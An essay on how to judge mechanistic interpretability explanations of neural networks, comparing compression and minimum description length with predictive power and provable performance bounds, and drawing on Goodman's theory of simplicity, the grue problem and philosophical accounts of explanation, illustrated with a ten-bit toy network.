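# Whether explanations of neural networks should be judged by compression or by predictive and bounding power

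## The question and the terms it needs

Mechanistic interpretability is the part of AI research that studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs by taking them apart. The result is usually a simplified model of the network, such as a claim that certain weights detect a particular feature or that the whole network implements a particular algorithm. Researchers disagree about how to judge these models. Some judge a model by compression, meaning how much shorter it is than a full description of what it explains. Others judge it by how accurately someone can predict the network's behaviour from it, or by how strong a guarantee about that behaviour it supports for a given amount of computation.

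The choice of standard decides which results count as progress. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, start from a case in which two teams analysed the same algorithmic task and explained the same model in ways that both looked valid but proposed contradictory mechanisms. Without a standard, a researcher can only suspend judgement or go by taste. Automation makes this more pressing, because people can optimise for whatever they can measure, as the slides of Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024) point out. Jason Gross, who works on interpretability and software verification, gave an example in episode *40* (2025) of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. OpenAI had used one GPT model to label the neurons of another, and he found it hard to say how far anyone should trust the labels or how much they helped, whereas a proof about the model could at least be graded.

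### Networks and claims about them

A neural network is a function that turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions, with some simple nonlinear steps in between. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights. Training sets the weights, which then determine the function. Someone who has the weights therefore has a complete and exact description of the network, but may still have no idea how it works.

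A mechanistic interpretation is an account of the algorithm that a neural network's weights carry out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes reverse engineering as breaking the network into parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does, and then testing them. In philosophy, the explanandum is the thing to be explained, such as the fact that a certain network is right 99.9% of the time, and the explanans is whatever explains it.

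An explanation can match a network's outputs and still be wrong about how the network produces them. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) call a match in outputs behavioural faithfulness and a match in intermediate steps explanatory faithfulness. Faithfulness in the strict sense is the second kind, the degree to which an interpretation matches what happens inside the network.

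### Ten bits, three explanations

Suppose an invented network reads ten bits and outputs one, so it has 2^10 = 1,024 possible inputs. The output equals the first input bit on 1,000 of them and is the opposite on the other 24. One explanation of the network is the rule "output the first bit". A second is the same rule with a list of the 24 exceptions, and a third is a full table of all 1,024 outputs.

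The description length of each is the number of bits needed to write it down in a stated code, and it depends on the code chosen. If the sender and receiver already hold the inputs in an agreed order, only the outputs have to be sent. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) uses this arrangement, calling the two parties Alice and Bob. The table then takes one bit per input, or 1,024 bits. If the code provides for ten rules of the form "output bit *k*", four bits are enough to pick one. Naming one exception takes ten bits, so the list of exceptions takes 240 bits and the patched rule 244, not counting the few bits that mark the end of the list.

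The list can be written in fewer bits because its order carries no information. There are about 2^161 ways to pick 24 items out of 1,024, so about 161 bits can identify the right set once the receiver has the number 24. *Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code* counts the bits needed to pick items out of a set in the same way. The limit to such shortening is the Kolmogorov complexity of the table, K(x), which is the length of the shortest program that outputs the string x.

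Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* illustrates Kolmogorov complexity (K) with strings of 10,000 bits. One string is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, which a one-line program can print. Another is a sequence of coin tosses, for which the shortest program almost certainly has to contain the string itself. No program can find the shortest program for every string, so in practice people use upper bounds on K. K is also an imperfect measure of structure. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) notes that a random string has nearly the highest complexity its length allows, yet "it's random" covers everything important about it.

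Practical work uses the minimum description length (MDL) rule instead. Given data D and a set of candidate hypotheses H written in restricted codes, one prefers the hypothesis that minimises

L(H) + L(D | H),

where L(H) is the number of bits for the hypothesis and L(D | H) the number of bits for the data once the receiver has the hypothesis. The second term pays for the errors. With the 1,024 outputs as the data, the bare rule costs 4 + 240 bits and the table costs 1,024 + 0. The rule wins easily.

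The patched rule, however, costs 244 + 0, exactly the same total as the bare rule. The sum does not settle whether the exceptions belong to the explanation or to its errors. This is a general feature of two-part codes: *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) points out that a hypothesis which allows only the observed data always reaches the minimum, so the real aim has to be a nearly minimal sum with a simple first part. Gauderis and colleagues deal with it by separating the terms. They call the first complexity and the second faithfulness, set a threshold for the second, and minimise the first. If the threshold is 97% of outputs, the four-bit rule passes. At 99% it fails and the list has to come in. (Their own threshold is stricter, since it applies to each component of the network and not just to the final output.)

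### Prediction

The rule predicts 1,000 of the 1,024 outputs correctly, or 97.7%. The other two explanations predict all of them, but they require searching a list or looking up an entry. Predictive power means accuracy for a given amount of computation, so these steps count too, though in a network this small the difference hardly matters.

MDL already rewards prediction. Grünwald shows that when a hypothesis assigns probabilities, the natural code for the data has length L(D | H) = −log P(D | H), so a better predictor leaves fewer bits to send. If the rule is read as "the first bit, with probability 1,000/1,024", the outputs take about 164 bits in all. MDL also counts the length of the hypothesis itself. In statistics this guards against overfitting, where a complicated curve passes through every observed point and then misses the next ones. Overfitting is a weaker objection to the table,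 since there are no further inputs for it to get wrong. It matters again for any network with too many inputs to run, because every explanation then rests on a small part of the behaviour.

People often want a single number rather than 1,024 separate predictions. An estimate is a best guess at that number, and its squared error is the square of the difference between the guess and the true value. Suppose that 16 of the exceptions begin with a 0 and 8 begin with a 1. The network then outputs a 1 on 512 + 16 − 8 = 520 inputs, a share of 0.508. The rule alone gives an estimate of 0.5, because half of all inputs begin with a 1, and the squared error is about 0.00006. Running the network on 100 random inputs gives an expected squared error of 0.0025, about forty times larger. The four-bit rule is therefore very good at estimating this average, although it is the worst of the three at predicting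 single outputs. This is partly luck, because the exceptions nearly cancel. If all 24 had begun with a 0, the squared error would have been nine times as large.

### Guarantees

An estimate can be too high or too low, whereas a lower bound is a number b proved to be no greater than the true score s. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) measures the tightness of a bound as the ratio b/s. Here the score is the share of inputs on which the network follows the rule, so s = 0.977.

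Two proofs are always available: the empty proof, which gives b = 0, and the brute-force proof, which runs the network on every input and gives b = s. Running the network on only some inputs requires no understanding of it either, and gives a bound that rises in proportion to the number of inputs checked that follow the rule. Checking 500 such inputs gives a bound of 500/1,024 and a tightness of 0.5. Brute force is quick for ten bits but scales badly. On AXRP, Gross said that checking every input takes about a minute for a small network that picks the largest of four numbers, and that for twenty numbers it would take roughly as much computation as training GPT-4.

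The bare rule does not improve on the straight line. Suppose someone tries 100 random inputs and 98 of them follow the rule. A statistician would estimate a score near 98%, but the proven bound is only 98/1,024, or 9.6%, because the untested inputs could all break the rule. Similarly, ARC never assumes in its own estimates that unseen behaviour looks like seen behaviour.

The list of exceptions does help prove an upper bound on the score. If we run the 24 listed inputs and the rule fails on each, we know that the score is at most 97.7%. The table supports the same proof, but someone must first search it for the 24 entries.

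| Explanation | Length | Outputs predicted correctly | Provable without running every input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule alone | 4 bits | 97.7% | No better than blind checking |
| Rule and 24 exceptions | 244 bits | 100% | Score is at most 97.7%, after 24 runs |
| Full table | 1,024 bits | 100% | The same, after 24 runs and a search of 1,024 entries |

The rule is the shortest of the three explanations, and the table is the longest. The rule is also the least accurate, while the patched rule and the table are equally accurate. The patched rule gives the best guarantees, followed by the table and then the rule. None of the three gives a useful lower bound, because they all describe only what the network does.

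A lower bound needs an argument from the weights. Suppose someone studies them and shows that the output can differ from the first bit only when bits two to six are all 1s. That condition holds for 32 inputs, so the rule must hold on the other 992. This gives a bound of 992/1,024, with a tightness of 0.992, without running the network. Running it on the remaining 32 inputs would make the bound exact. This is a small example of a compact proof, which is a proof of a limit on performance that is much shorter than checking every input.

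The same discovery also shortens the complete description from 244 bits to 52. The rule takes 4 bits, specifying which positions must hold which values takes 16, and the outputs on the inputs in question take 32. The discovery therefore improves the explanation by both standards, which is probably what most researchers hope will happen in general.

But the 52 bits leave out the argument from the weights, which has its own length. When Gross speaks of proofs as a measure of compression, he means the length of the proof, or the time it takes to check. That length can differ from the length of the description. For example, a network may contain many small weights that cancel out on average and do nothing. They add nothing to a description of the network's behaviour, but Gross reports that proving they do nothing in the worst case is quite hard.

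### The two standards

Serious defenders of compression require more of an explanation than brevity, since "Output 0" is short too. In the strongest version of the view, Gauderis and colleagues prefer the most concise of all faithful explanations whose parts add up to the whole. This is the old preference for the simplest theory "other things being equal", as Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* phrases it, except that a measurable threshold replaces the "other things being equal" condition. The case for it is that regularity makes compression possible, so the number of bits saved measures how much structure has been found. Wilkenfeld, in *Understanding as Compression*, goes further and holds that to understand something is to be able to regenerate a lot of useful information from a little. He describes a student who had memorised an entire logic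 proof for an exam and would have been lost had he forgotten one step. A logician who can rebuild the proof from a few ideas understands it better, despite storing much less.

On the other side, Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, likewise want researchers to judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Those who want proofs ask for the tightest bound for a given length of proof.

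ARC's *Competing with sampling* presents the most radical version of the predictive standard. It allows an explanation to be as large as the network and as unreadable to humans, but an algorithm given the explanation must estimate the network's average output at least as well as random sampling can in the same time. If there is time for N runs, the squared error must be no more than the variance of the output divided by N, which is the expected squared error from averaging N random samples. An explanation that simply contained the answer would pass this test, so ARC requires good estimates, on average, for a whole family of questions drawn at random. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports an estimate of this kind that beats sampling for one class of networks with random weights. The claim that the same is possible for trained networks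 in general is a conjecture, which the paper itself calls bold.

ARC's version still limits length, since the explanation may not be much larger than the network. Within that limit, a shorter explanation is not judged better, though ARC has separately proposed a score in bits called surprise accounting. ARC gives the example of a circuit with 100 input bits, of which only the first ten matter. The circuit happens to output a 1 on 49% of the 1,024 combinations of those ten bits. For ARC, a good explanation only needs to identify which bits matter, because the 49% is due to chance and is found by running the 1,024 cases. Someone who counts bits would also start by identifying those ten, but would still have to count the table of outputs for their combinations, which could take up to 1,024 bits.

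## Goodman's measure of simplicity and its dependence on vocabulary

The bare rule in the ten-bit example took four bits because the code provided for ten rules of the form "output bit *k*". In another code it might take more, and some other rule might take four. Starting in the 1940s, the American philosopher Nelson Goodman (1906–1998) studied whether any principle can guide the choice of code. He began with the vocabularies of theories and later turned to hypotheses.

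### Why counting terms fails

A predicate is a term that is true or false of things. "Is red" has one place and "is a parent of" has two. The basis of a theory is the set of predicates it leaves undefined, also called its primitives, which it uses to define every other term. Goodman (1944), in *On the simplicity of ideas*, argued that people want a small basis for much the same reasons that they want a theory at all. Defining a term from the others means finding a connection in the subject matter. Someone who thought such economies trivial could leave every term primitive, but would then have no system. *The Test of Simplicity* (1958) went further, arguing that simplicity is often one of the tests of truth, rather than something scientists look for only for elegance, after they have found a true system.

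This is a good reason to drop terms that the other terms already define. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes an "anti-superfluity" principle, which removes only what explains nothing, from an "anti-quantity" principle, which favors fewer posits even when all of them help explain something. The first is fairly uncontroversial. A measure of simplicity has to support the second as well, because people also want to rank theories that contain nothing superfluous.

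Counting primitives is a poor measure of simplicity because several primitives can be combined into one. For example, "*x* is a parent of *y*" and "*z* employs *w*" can be replaced by a four-place predicate F(*x*, *y*, *z*, *w*) that holds when both are true. As long as somebody employs somebody, *x* is a parent of *y* exactly when F(*x*, *y*, *z*, *w*) holds for some *z* and *w*. The second predicate can be recovered in the same way. A hundred two-place predicates could be combined into a single 200-place predicate without anyone learning more about parents or employers.

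A change of vocabulary can also make a set of laws look simple. Scorzato, in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman’s New Riddle of induction*, describes a theory whose only hypothesis is Ξ = 0. One can write each law as a quantity that equals zero, such as force minus mass times acceleration, and define Ξ as the sum of the squares of these quantities, which is zero only if every law holds. Scorzato points out that counting the kinds of entity a theory posits has the same problem, since one can introduce a single kind that covers all the others.

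### Places, symmetry and replacement

Goodman gave each predicate a complexity value that depends on its number of places and on structural properties such as symmetry. The value of a basis is the sum of the values of its predicates. He set out the method in a 1949 article and in *The Structure of Appearance* (1951).

The values must follow a rule about replacement. One basis can replace another if all the predicates of the second are definable from those of the first by logic alone. If bases of kind B can always replace bases of kind A, but not the other way round, then kind B must have the higher value, because it can define everything kind A can and more.

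Symmetry is an example. "Is a sibling of" is symmetric because it holds in both directions or in neither. Every symmetric two-place predicate is a two-place predicate, so the general kind can always replace the symmetric kind. But the symmetric kind cannot always replace the general kind, even in a world of two people. Suppose Ann is Bob's parent. A symmetric predicate treats Ann and Bob exactly alike, so no definition built from it by logic alone can pick out which of them is the parent. The general kind must therefore have the higher value. Under Goodman's 1955 axioms, the values of two otherwise comparable kinds of predicate differ by exactly the difference in their degrees of symmetry.

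Goodman had more trouble with the packed predicate F. Any parent and child who fill its first two places can be combined with any employer and employee who fill the last two, a property he called self-completeness. In *An improvement in the theory of simplicity*, Goodman (1950) compared a basis of two two-place predicates with a basis of one four-place predicate of this kind. By his original method, the first basis has the value 6, or 3 for each predicate. The second has four places and only one "joint", as he called it, for a value of 5, so packing still made the basis look simpler by one point.

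This did not break the replacement rule, because the rule covered only one-way replacement and each of the two kinds can always replace the other. So Goodman proposed a second requirement, that two kinds that can always replace each other must have the same value unless something indicates otherwise.

Goodman did not measure simplicity in bits, but a bit count gives the same result as his amended rule, that packing two predicates into one saves nothing. Among five people there are 20 ordered pairs of different people, so recording who is whose parent takes 20 bits, and recording who employs whom takes another 20. F needs no more than these 40 bits, because the two lists determine where it holds. A four-place predicate without this structure would take at least 120 bits, one for each ordered list of four different people. A symmetric two-place predicate takes only ten, one for each unordered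 pair.

Some predicates can hold between a thing and itself. For example, some people admire themselves and others do not. Goodman (1952), in *New notes on simplicity*, split such a predicate before assigning values to its parts. "Admires" would become "admires himself or herself", which has one place, and "admires someone else", which has two. He had tried to account for self-application directly in the calculation, but the rules became unwieldy.

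Suppes (1956), in *Nelson Goodman on the Concept of Logical Simplicity*, agreed with the general direction of this work but found several faults in its execution. The most damaging concerns predicates that depend on one another. Suppose one basis contains only "is at least as tall as", and a second also contains "is the same height as". The extra predicate adds nothing, because two people are the same height when each is at least as tall as the other. Yet the second basis has a higher total value, because Goodman's system gives every predicate a positive value. The logician Alfred Tarski had shown that, for a wide class of bases, a single two-place predicate can replace the whole basis. Suppes noted that, as a result, two bases that can replace each other may differ in value by more than any fixed amount.

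Goodman could avoid this problem because his rule compares kinds of basis, and he did not let connections between predicates count in defining a kind. Suppes thought this exclusion made the measure almost useless, because serious theories with several predicates almost always have postulates that connect them, while Tarski's single predicates are so odd that nobody wants to base a theory on them. Suppes preferred two measures by John Kemeny, which give the two height vocabularies the same value. He also objected to the postulate that fixed the numerical values, because the choice of unit is a matter of convenience, like the choice between Fahrenheit and Centigrade, and has no bearing on simplicity.

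Suppes's objection seems right to me for actual theories, but it doesn't refute Goodman's main point, which is that anyone comparing the lengths of two statements must first say how much each word counts.

### Safety, strength and simplicity

In *Safety, Strength, Simplicity* (1961) Goodman turned from vocabularies to hypotheses. Suppose every maple examined so far is deciduous. This evidence fits the hypothesis that all maples are deciduous. It also fits a weaker hypothesis, that all maples are deciduous except perhaps those in a town called Eagleville, and a stronger one, that all maples are deciduous and so are the sassafras trees in Eagleville.

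The boldest hypothesis implies the plain one, which in turn implies the cautious one. The cautious hypothesis is therefore the safest, since fewer observations could refute it, and the boldest is the strongest, since it has the most consequences. Yet people choose the plain hypothesis, which is neither the safest nor the strongest. Goodman concluded that simplicity is a separate consideration that can outweigh gains in either safety or strength.

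Safety in a hypothesis resembles caution in a proven bound. A lower bound of 50% on a network's score is safer than one of 90%, and is usually easier to prove. Unlike a proven bound, though, even the safest of Goodman's hypotheses could turn out to be false, because it covers every maple outside Eagleville and nobody has examined them all.

Strength resembles predictive content, since a stronger hypothesis settles more cases in advance, but it is not the same as predictive power. Strength depends only on what follows from the hypothesis, so a false hypothesis can be very strong. It does not depend on how much computation the predictions require or how good a numerical estimate is. For example, "the average output is exactly 0.9" is a stronger claim about the ten-bit network than "the average output is between 0.4 and 0.6", but it is badly wrong.

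### Green, grue and the first bit

The Eagleville hypotheses look longer than the plain one because English has a word for maples but none for maples outside Eagleville. Goodman's best-known argument shows how much the choice of vocabulary matters. An object is grue if it is green and first observed before some future time *t*, or if it is blue and not observed before *t*. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, so the hypotheses "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well, although they disagree about every emerald not observed before *t*.

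The second hypothesis seems more complicated when green and blue are the basic terms, because the definition of grue then mentions a time. But a speaker could start instead with grue and "bleen", which applies to objects that are blue if observed before *t* and green otherwise. That speaker would have to define green as "grue if observed before *t*, and bleen otherwise", so the definition of green would mention a time. Quine made the general point that when the basic concepts of one conceptual scheme are derived in another, and vice versa, the hypothesis that is simpler in one scheme may be more complicated in the other.

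The same thing can happen with the ten-bit network. Let *g* be 1 when the first two input bits differ and 0 when they are the same. Suppose someone has tested the network only on inputs whose second bit is 0. On those inputs *g* equals the first bit, so the rules "output the first bit" and "output *g*" are equally accurate. The two rules disagree on all 512 inputs whose second bit is 1.

In a code that names the ten input bits, the first rule, "output the first bit", takes four bits. The second rule, "output *g*", takes more than eight because it must name two input bits and an operation that compares them. Another code names *g* and bits two to ten. These ten values also determine the input completely, because the first bit is 1 exactly when *g* and the second bit differ. In this code, "output *g*" takes four bits and "output the first bit" takes more than eight. The network is the same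 in both cases, and the two codes can express the same rules.

### What the invariance theorem leaves open

The usual reply comes from the theory of Kolmogorov complexity. Let U and V be two universal programming languages, meaning languages in which one can write any program at all, and let K_U(*x*) and K_V(*x*) be the Kolmogorov complexity of the string *x* in each. The invariance theorem states that

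K_U(*x*) ≤ K_V(*x*) + *c*,

where *c* depends on the two languages but not on *x*. The proof is short. Write an interpreter for V in the language U, and put it in front of the shortest V program for *x*. The result is a U program for *x*, and *c* is the length of the interpreter. For very long strings *c* becomes negligible, so the choice of language seems not to matter.

A comparison between two strings needs the theorem in both directions. Let *c* be the cost of interpreting V in U, and *d* the cost of interpreting U in V. If *x* is simpler than *y* in V, then K_U(*x*) is at most K_V(*x*) + *c*, while K_U(*y*) is at least K_V(*y*) − *d*. The order is therefore certain to survive the change of language only if

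K_V(*y*) − K_V(*x*) > *c* + *d*.

Two reasonably compact languages easily meet this condition for Grünwald's repeated pattern and coin tosses, since the gap is nearly 10,000 bits. The two rules for the ten-bit network differ by only a few bits, while an interpreter for an ordinary programming language can be many thousands of bits long. In that case, the theorem doesn't establish which rule is shorter.

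The theorem also doesn't limit how large the constants can be. For any string *x* and any language V, one can design a language U in which the program "0" prints *x*, and a "1" followed by a V program does whatever that program does in V. Then *x* has a complexity of one bit in U, and every other string has a complexity at most one bit higher than in V. This repeats the Ξ = 0 construction in a programming language. If *x* is the full table of the ten-bit network's 1,024 outputs, the whole table has a complexity of one bit in U. The theorem still holds, because the constant for translating back into V is roughly as large as the complexity of *x* in V.

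One could restrict the comparison to languages that are short to describe, but that requires choosing a language in which to measure the descriptions. The restriction would not help in the grue case, because translating between the two codes for the network takes one small definition in either direction, and the difference in length between the two rules comes from that same definition. The theorem also applies only to universal languages, and a code that can only pick one of ten rules cannot express an interpreter for another language.

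### Entrenchment and measurement

Goodman's own answer, in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), was to look at how predicates had been used in past predictions. People have often used "green" to make predictions about unobserved cases and have never used "grue" in this way, so he called "green" the better entrenched predicate. When two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well but conflict about unobserved cases, Goodman chose the one with the much better entrenched predicates. A new word can also be entrenched, because it inherits the record of any older word that applies to the same things.

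Goodman did not claim that entrenched predicates are more likely to lead to true predictions. In 1984 he still held that an induction requires "right categorization", and that a system of categories is not itself true or false (Goodman 1984). Critics find this unsatisfying, and Sober observes that it makes no difference that one hypothesis uses familiar vocabulary and the other a made-up word, unless familiarity bears on what we ought to believe. Entrenchment also gives little help in a new field. The quantities inside a trained network have hardly any history of being used in successful predictions, and the network may well compute with combinations that nobody has a word for.

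Scorzato looks for an asymmetry in measurement instead. He requires any single direct measurement to give a central value surrounded by a convex region of error, meaning one with no gaps or dents. A thermometer reading can be 20 degrees give or take one, but it cannot be "about 20 or about 30". When an observer measures the colour of an emerald very close to time *t*, the small uncertainties in wavelength and time together form one box. In the vocabulary of grue and bleen, the box splits in two, because the observer cannot tell whether the observation came before or after *t*. Someone could still claim to measure grue directly, but only with an error region large enough to cover both pieces, and so with less accuracy.

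Scorzato builds this into a definition of complexity. A model must include its assumptions and a list of the quantities taken to be directly measurable, with their precision. Two formulations are equivalent only if they are logically equivalent and let people measure the same things with the same precision. The complexity of a model is the length of its assumptions in the shortest equivalent formulation. Ξ = 0 does not count as an equivalent formulation because nobody can measure Ξ directly with a connected region of error and still recover the precision of the original measurements. Scorzato says length is still necessary because a simple rule with a long list of exceptions can use only perfectly natural properties.

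This breaks the symmetry between green and grue, which the invariance theorem could not do. The weakness is that Scorzato lets whoever builds a model choose, within his constraints, which measurements are direct, and he calls the line between direct and derived measurements "largely conventional". Part of the choice of vocabulary therefore returns as a choice of what to measure. He replies that the nature of the problem settles what people can measure. That is plausible for emeralds, since we have colorimeters and clocks but no instrument that measures grue. It helps much less with the ten-bit network, where anyone can read *g* as exactly as the first bit, and an exact reading has no region of error that could split.

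### Comparing the lengths of explanations

A claim that one explanation is shorter than another is therefore incomplete unless the vocabulary is specified. Both explanations have to use the same code, and the definition of any special term has to count toward the length. Even then, the result extends to other codes only when the difference in length is larger than the length translation can add, or when translation affects both explanations equally.

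The ten-bit network is an example of the second kind. The description that used the discovery about bits two to six took 52 bits, and the rule with its 24 exceptions took 244. The rule is a few bits longer in the code that names *g*, but both descriptions contain it, so the gap of 192 bits remains. A code with a ready-made symbol for the exact set of 24 exceptions would reverse the order, but defining that symbol in the original code takes about 161 bits, and including the definition makes the patched rule the longer description again. Counting the bits needed for definitions cannot decide between "output the first bit" and "output *g*", because each is short in one code and each code can define the other's terms in equally few bits. Counting an explanation's bits against a set of alternatives raises the same difficulty, since someone has to choose the set.

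Judging explanations by prediction avoids only part of the problem. A rule's accuracy is the same in every vocabulary, and so is a proven bound, although the length of the proof is not. But the two rules are equally accurate on the tested inputs, so past success doesn't favor either one, just as it doesn't favor green over grue. However, someone studying a network doesn't have to wait for new cases, as someone studying emeralds might. They can run the network on an input whose second bit is 1, or prove from the weights what it does on all 512 such inputs.

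## Whether an explanation must be simpler than what it explains

Anyone can compare the lengths of two explanations of a network if both are written in the same code. Comparing an explanation with what it explains is harder, because people who study the same network may want to explain different things. Some want to explain the weights, some the whole function from inputs to outputs, and some a single regularity, such as the network's 99.9% accuracy.

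Suppose the ten-bit network has 100 weights of 32 bits each, or 3,200 bits in total. The function it computes takes 1,024 bits as a table. The regularity "the output equals the first input bit on 1,000 of the 1,024 inputs" takes only about 14 bits, four for the rule and ten for the count. The 52-bit description, which used the discovery about bits two to six, implies both the function and the regularity. It is about a twentieth as long as the table but almost four times as long as the regularity. The complexity gap, which is the difference in complexity between an explanans and its explanandum, therefore has opposite signs in the two cases. If the explanans must also include the argument from the weights, it exceeds the regularity by even more.

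Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, distinguishes explaining a single prediction, by picking out the input features that led to it, from explaining the whole function, by approximating it with a simpler model such as a decision tree. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold that interpretability researchers mainly want to explain how a network generalises, meaning how it uses regularities in its training data to deal with new inputs.

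### Understanding as compression

Wilkenfeld's theory of understanding is the most direct philosophical case for simplicity. On his account, one person understands something better than another, in a given context, to the extent that she can generate more useful information about it from an accurate representation with a shorter description. This allows for some understanding without much compression. In one of his examples, he comes home late because a meeting ran long. His six-year-old daughter knows this is why he is late but can infer nothing further from it, and he grants her some understanding. His spouse, who has been stuck in meetings before, can infer much more from the same fact and so understands his lateness better.

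Scientists often explain simple things by complicated ones. Newton's law of gravitation fits on one line, but arguably nobody really understands it without relating it to the distortion of space-time by mass. Statistical mechanics explains everyday heat transfer by the motion of huge numbers of molecules.

Wilkenfeld replies that understanding is a mental state and must therefore fit into a person's mind. People who understand heat, for example, remember some general principles and can work out details when they need them. He argues that the smallest mental state sufficient for understanding a vastly complicated phenomenon must fit into a person's mind if it is what we attribute to her when we say that she understands. If it fits, it is simpler than the phenomenon.

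The last step works only because Wilkenfeld assumes that the phenomenon itself is too complicated to hold in mind. But a person can hold Newton's law in mind, or the statement that a network is right 99.9% of the time, along with a longer explanation of it. A defender of compression could reply that we should count everything the explanation covers. General relativity covers many cases that Newton's law gets wrong, so it may still be a short account of everything it covers. Likewise, an explanation of a network's accuracy usually has consequences for many individual outputs. But on this reply, the regularity is no longer the only thing being explained.

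In Wilkenfeld's treatment of overfitting, which explanation is better depends on what one wants to explain. He considers 22 noisy data points that roughly follow a quadratic curve. A tenth-degree polynomial fits them more closely, and by his definition it is better to remember the polynomial than the quadratic plus the exact error at each point. He accepts that the polynomial is better for someone who wants to understand only those points. The quadratic is better only if they also want to understand future data.

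Saving bits is not enough for understanding either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who also link explanation to compression, point out that a zip file is not obviously easier to understand than the original. Wilkenfeld handles such cases by counting only compression that a person could use. His example, taken from an objection to an earlier theory, is propositional logic built entirely from one connective, the Sheffer stroke, which means "not both". This system has fewer basic terms than the usual one, but most people find it much harder to work with.

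*In defense of epicycles* (Endress, 2023) gives evidence from psychology that formal simplicity is a poor guide to what people find easy. People notice mirror symmetry in a figure more readily than a repeated shape, although mirroring a shape takes one more operation than copying it. In Ptolemy's astronomy, planets move on small circles (epicycles) whose centres move on larger circles. Endress cites Lucio Russo's argument that this was the most efficient way for astronomers to compute a planet's apparent position with ruler and compass. They could also make the description more precise by adding circles. A longer explanation can therefore have more predictive power, since predictive power depends on how much computation the predictions take.

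### Unification

Wilkenfeld grants that his main idea is close to an older one, that to explain is to unify. Michael Friedman proposed a version of this older idea in 1974, and Philip Kitcher developed another in 1981 and 1989. Kitcher's version starts with argument patterns. A pattern contains sentences with dummy letters, such as "organisms homozygous for A develop P", along with instructions for replacing the letters and a note of which sentences are premises and which are conclusions. In this example, one instruction is to replace A with the name of an allele (a gene variant).

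Kitcher held that a set of patterns explains more if it covers more phenomena, contains fewer patterns and sets stricter limits on what can replace the letters in them, a property he called stringency. Stringency excludes patterns like "if *p* then *q*; *p*; therefore *q*", which cover nearly everything because any sentences can replace the letters. Newton's mechanics does well on all three counts, since the same few laws apply to planets, projectiles and tides.

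On this view, explanation itself depends on simplicity. Prasetya (2022), in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, applied the view to a medical network that Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, had used to argue the opposite. The 18-layer network judges the density of breast tissue on mammograms, because dense tissue is a risk factor for cancer. Its developers trained it on 41,479 images and tested it on 8,977 others. It agreed with expert assessments 77% of the time when choosing among four categories, and 87% of the time when it only had to separate dense from non-dense tissue.

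Prasetya treated each run of the network as an argument from the pixels and the weights to a classification. He found these arguments stringent because only numbers that represent pixels can replace the dummy letters. But the arguments cover only images of breast tissue, and each weight adds a premise. He concluded that the network has no unifying explanation unless someone can derive its weights from a smaller set of principles.

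One could join these premises into a single conjunction and count it as one premise. Prasetya calls this gerrymandering and relies on "any intuitive measure" to say that there are too many premises. Goodman had the same problem with packed predicates and needed a special rule to deal with it. Kitcher offered no precise measure of stringency and admitted that there may be no definite way to weigh it against the number of patterns and the range of conclusions.

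### The indefeasibility thesis

Erasmus and colleagues argue that if something has an explanation, it remains explainable however complex that explanation becomes. They call this the indefeasibility thesis and argue for it using four accounts of explanation from the philosophy of science.

The deductive-nomological account, which Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed in 1948, requires that what is explained follow logically from true premises, at least one of which is a law. For example, a steel bearing moves across a table because someone has brought a magnet near it and magnetic fields attract all ferrous metals. A physicist could replace this law with several detailed laws that jointly imply it. In general, if the law L and the evidence E imply *x*, and the laws L₁ to Lₙ imply L, then L₁ to Lₙ and E also imply *x*. The deduction is longer but still valid. Adding an irrelevant true premise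 also leaves it valid, though Erasmus and colleagues agree that this makes the explanation worse.

Hempel's inductive-statistical account replaces the strict law with a statistical one. A mutated *BRCA1* gene makes breast cancer more likely, which helps explain why a patient with the mutation has the disease. Further premises may raise or lower the probability, but Erasmus and colleagues say the process of explanation remains the same.

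The other two accounts concern causes. Wesley Salmon's causal-mechanical account explains an event by the causal processes that led to it and their interactions, as when two sound waves cancel each other. New mechanists explain a phenomenon by parts and their activities, as when biologists describe how a cell makes proteins. According to Erasmus and colleagues, a causal explanation remains causal when more detail is added, and a complicated mechanism is still a mechanism.

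The statistical case is the weakest of the four. Erasmus and colleagues acknowledge that if the mutation made cancer less likely, nobody could use it to explain why the patient has cancer. A further true premise might have this effect on an explanation that had seemed successful. They answer that the explanation would become less successful, but that the same kind of reasoning could still explain the cancer. The new premise would weaken the explanation through its content rather than the length it adds, and even a very short premise could do this.

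Erasmus and colleagues then apply the accounts to the mammogram network. Their deductive explanation of one classification lists all the weights, the network's layout, the pixel values and the rule that the network assigns each image to the most probable class. They use the statistical account to explain the network's overall accuracy, citing the training procedure and the training images. The explanation of accuracy could be quite short, but it is not a mechanistic interpretation, because it does not describe the algorithm that the weights carry out.

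They argue that complexity does reduce understanding, because understanding requires both an explanation and a person who can grasp it. They define interpretation as replacing an explanation with one that is easier to understand, which sometimes means explaining less. For example, suppose a network computes the absolute value of its input. Someone who cares only about positive inputs can use the simpler function *f*(*x*) = *x*. This explanation is shorter because it covers only part of the network's behavior.

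### The critics of the thesis

Erasmus and Brunet (2022), in *Interpretability and Unification*, replied to Prasetya that Kitcher's explanations are deductive arguments, and that Prasetya had accepted the thesis for deductive explanations. An argument with extra premises may no longer belong to the set that best unifies our beliefs, but it can still belong to a set that unifies them less well, which would make it a worse explanation but still an explanation. This reply works only if an argument from any set that unifies our beliefs to some degree counts as an explanation. If only arguments from the best set count, then extra premises can turn an explanation into a non-explanation, and the thesis is false for Kitcher's account.

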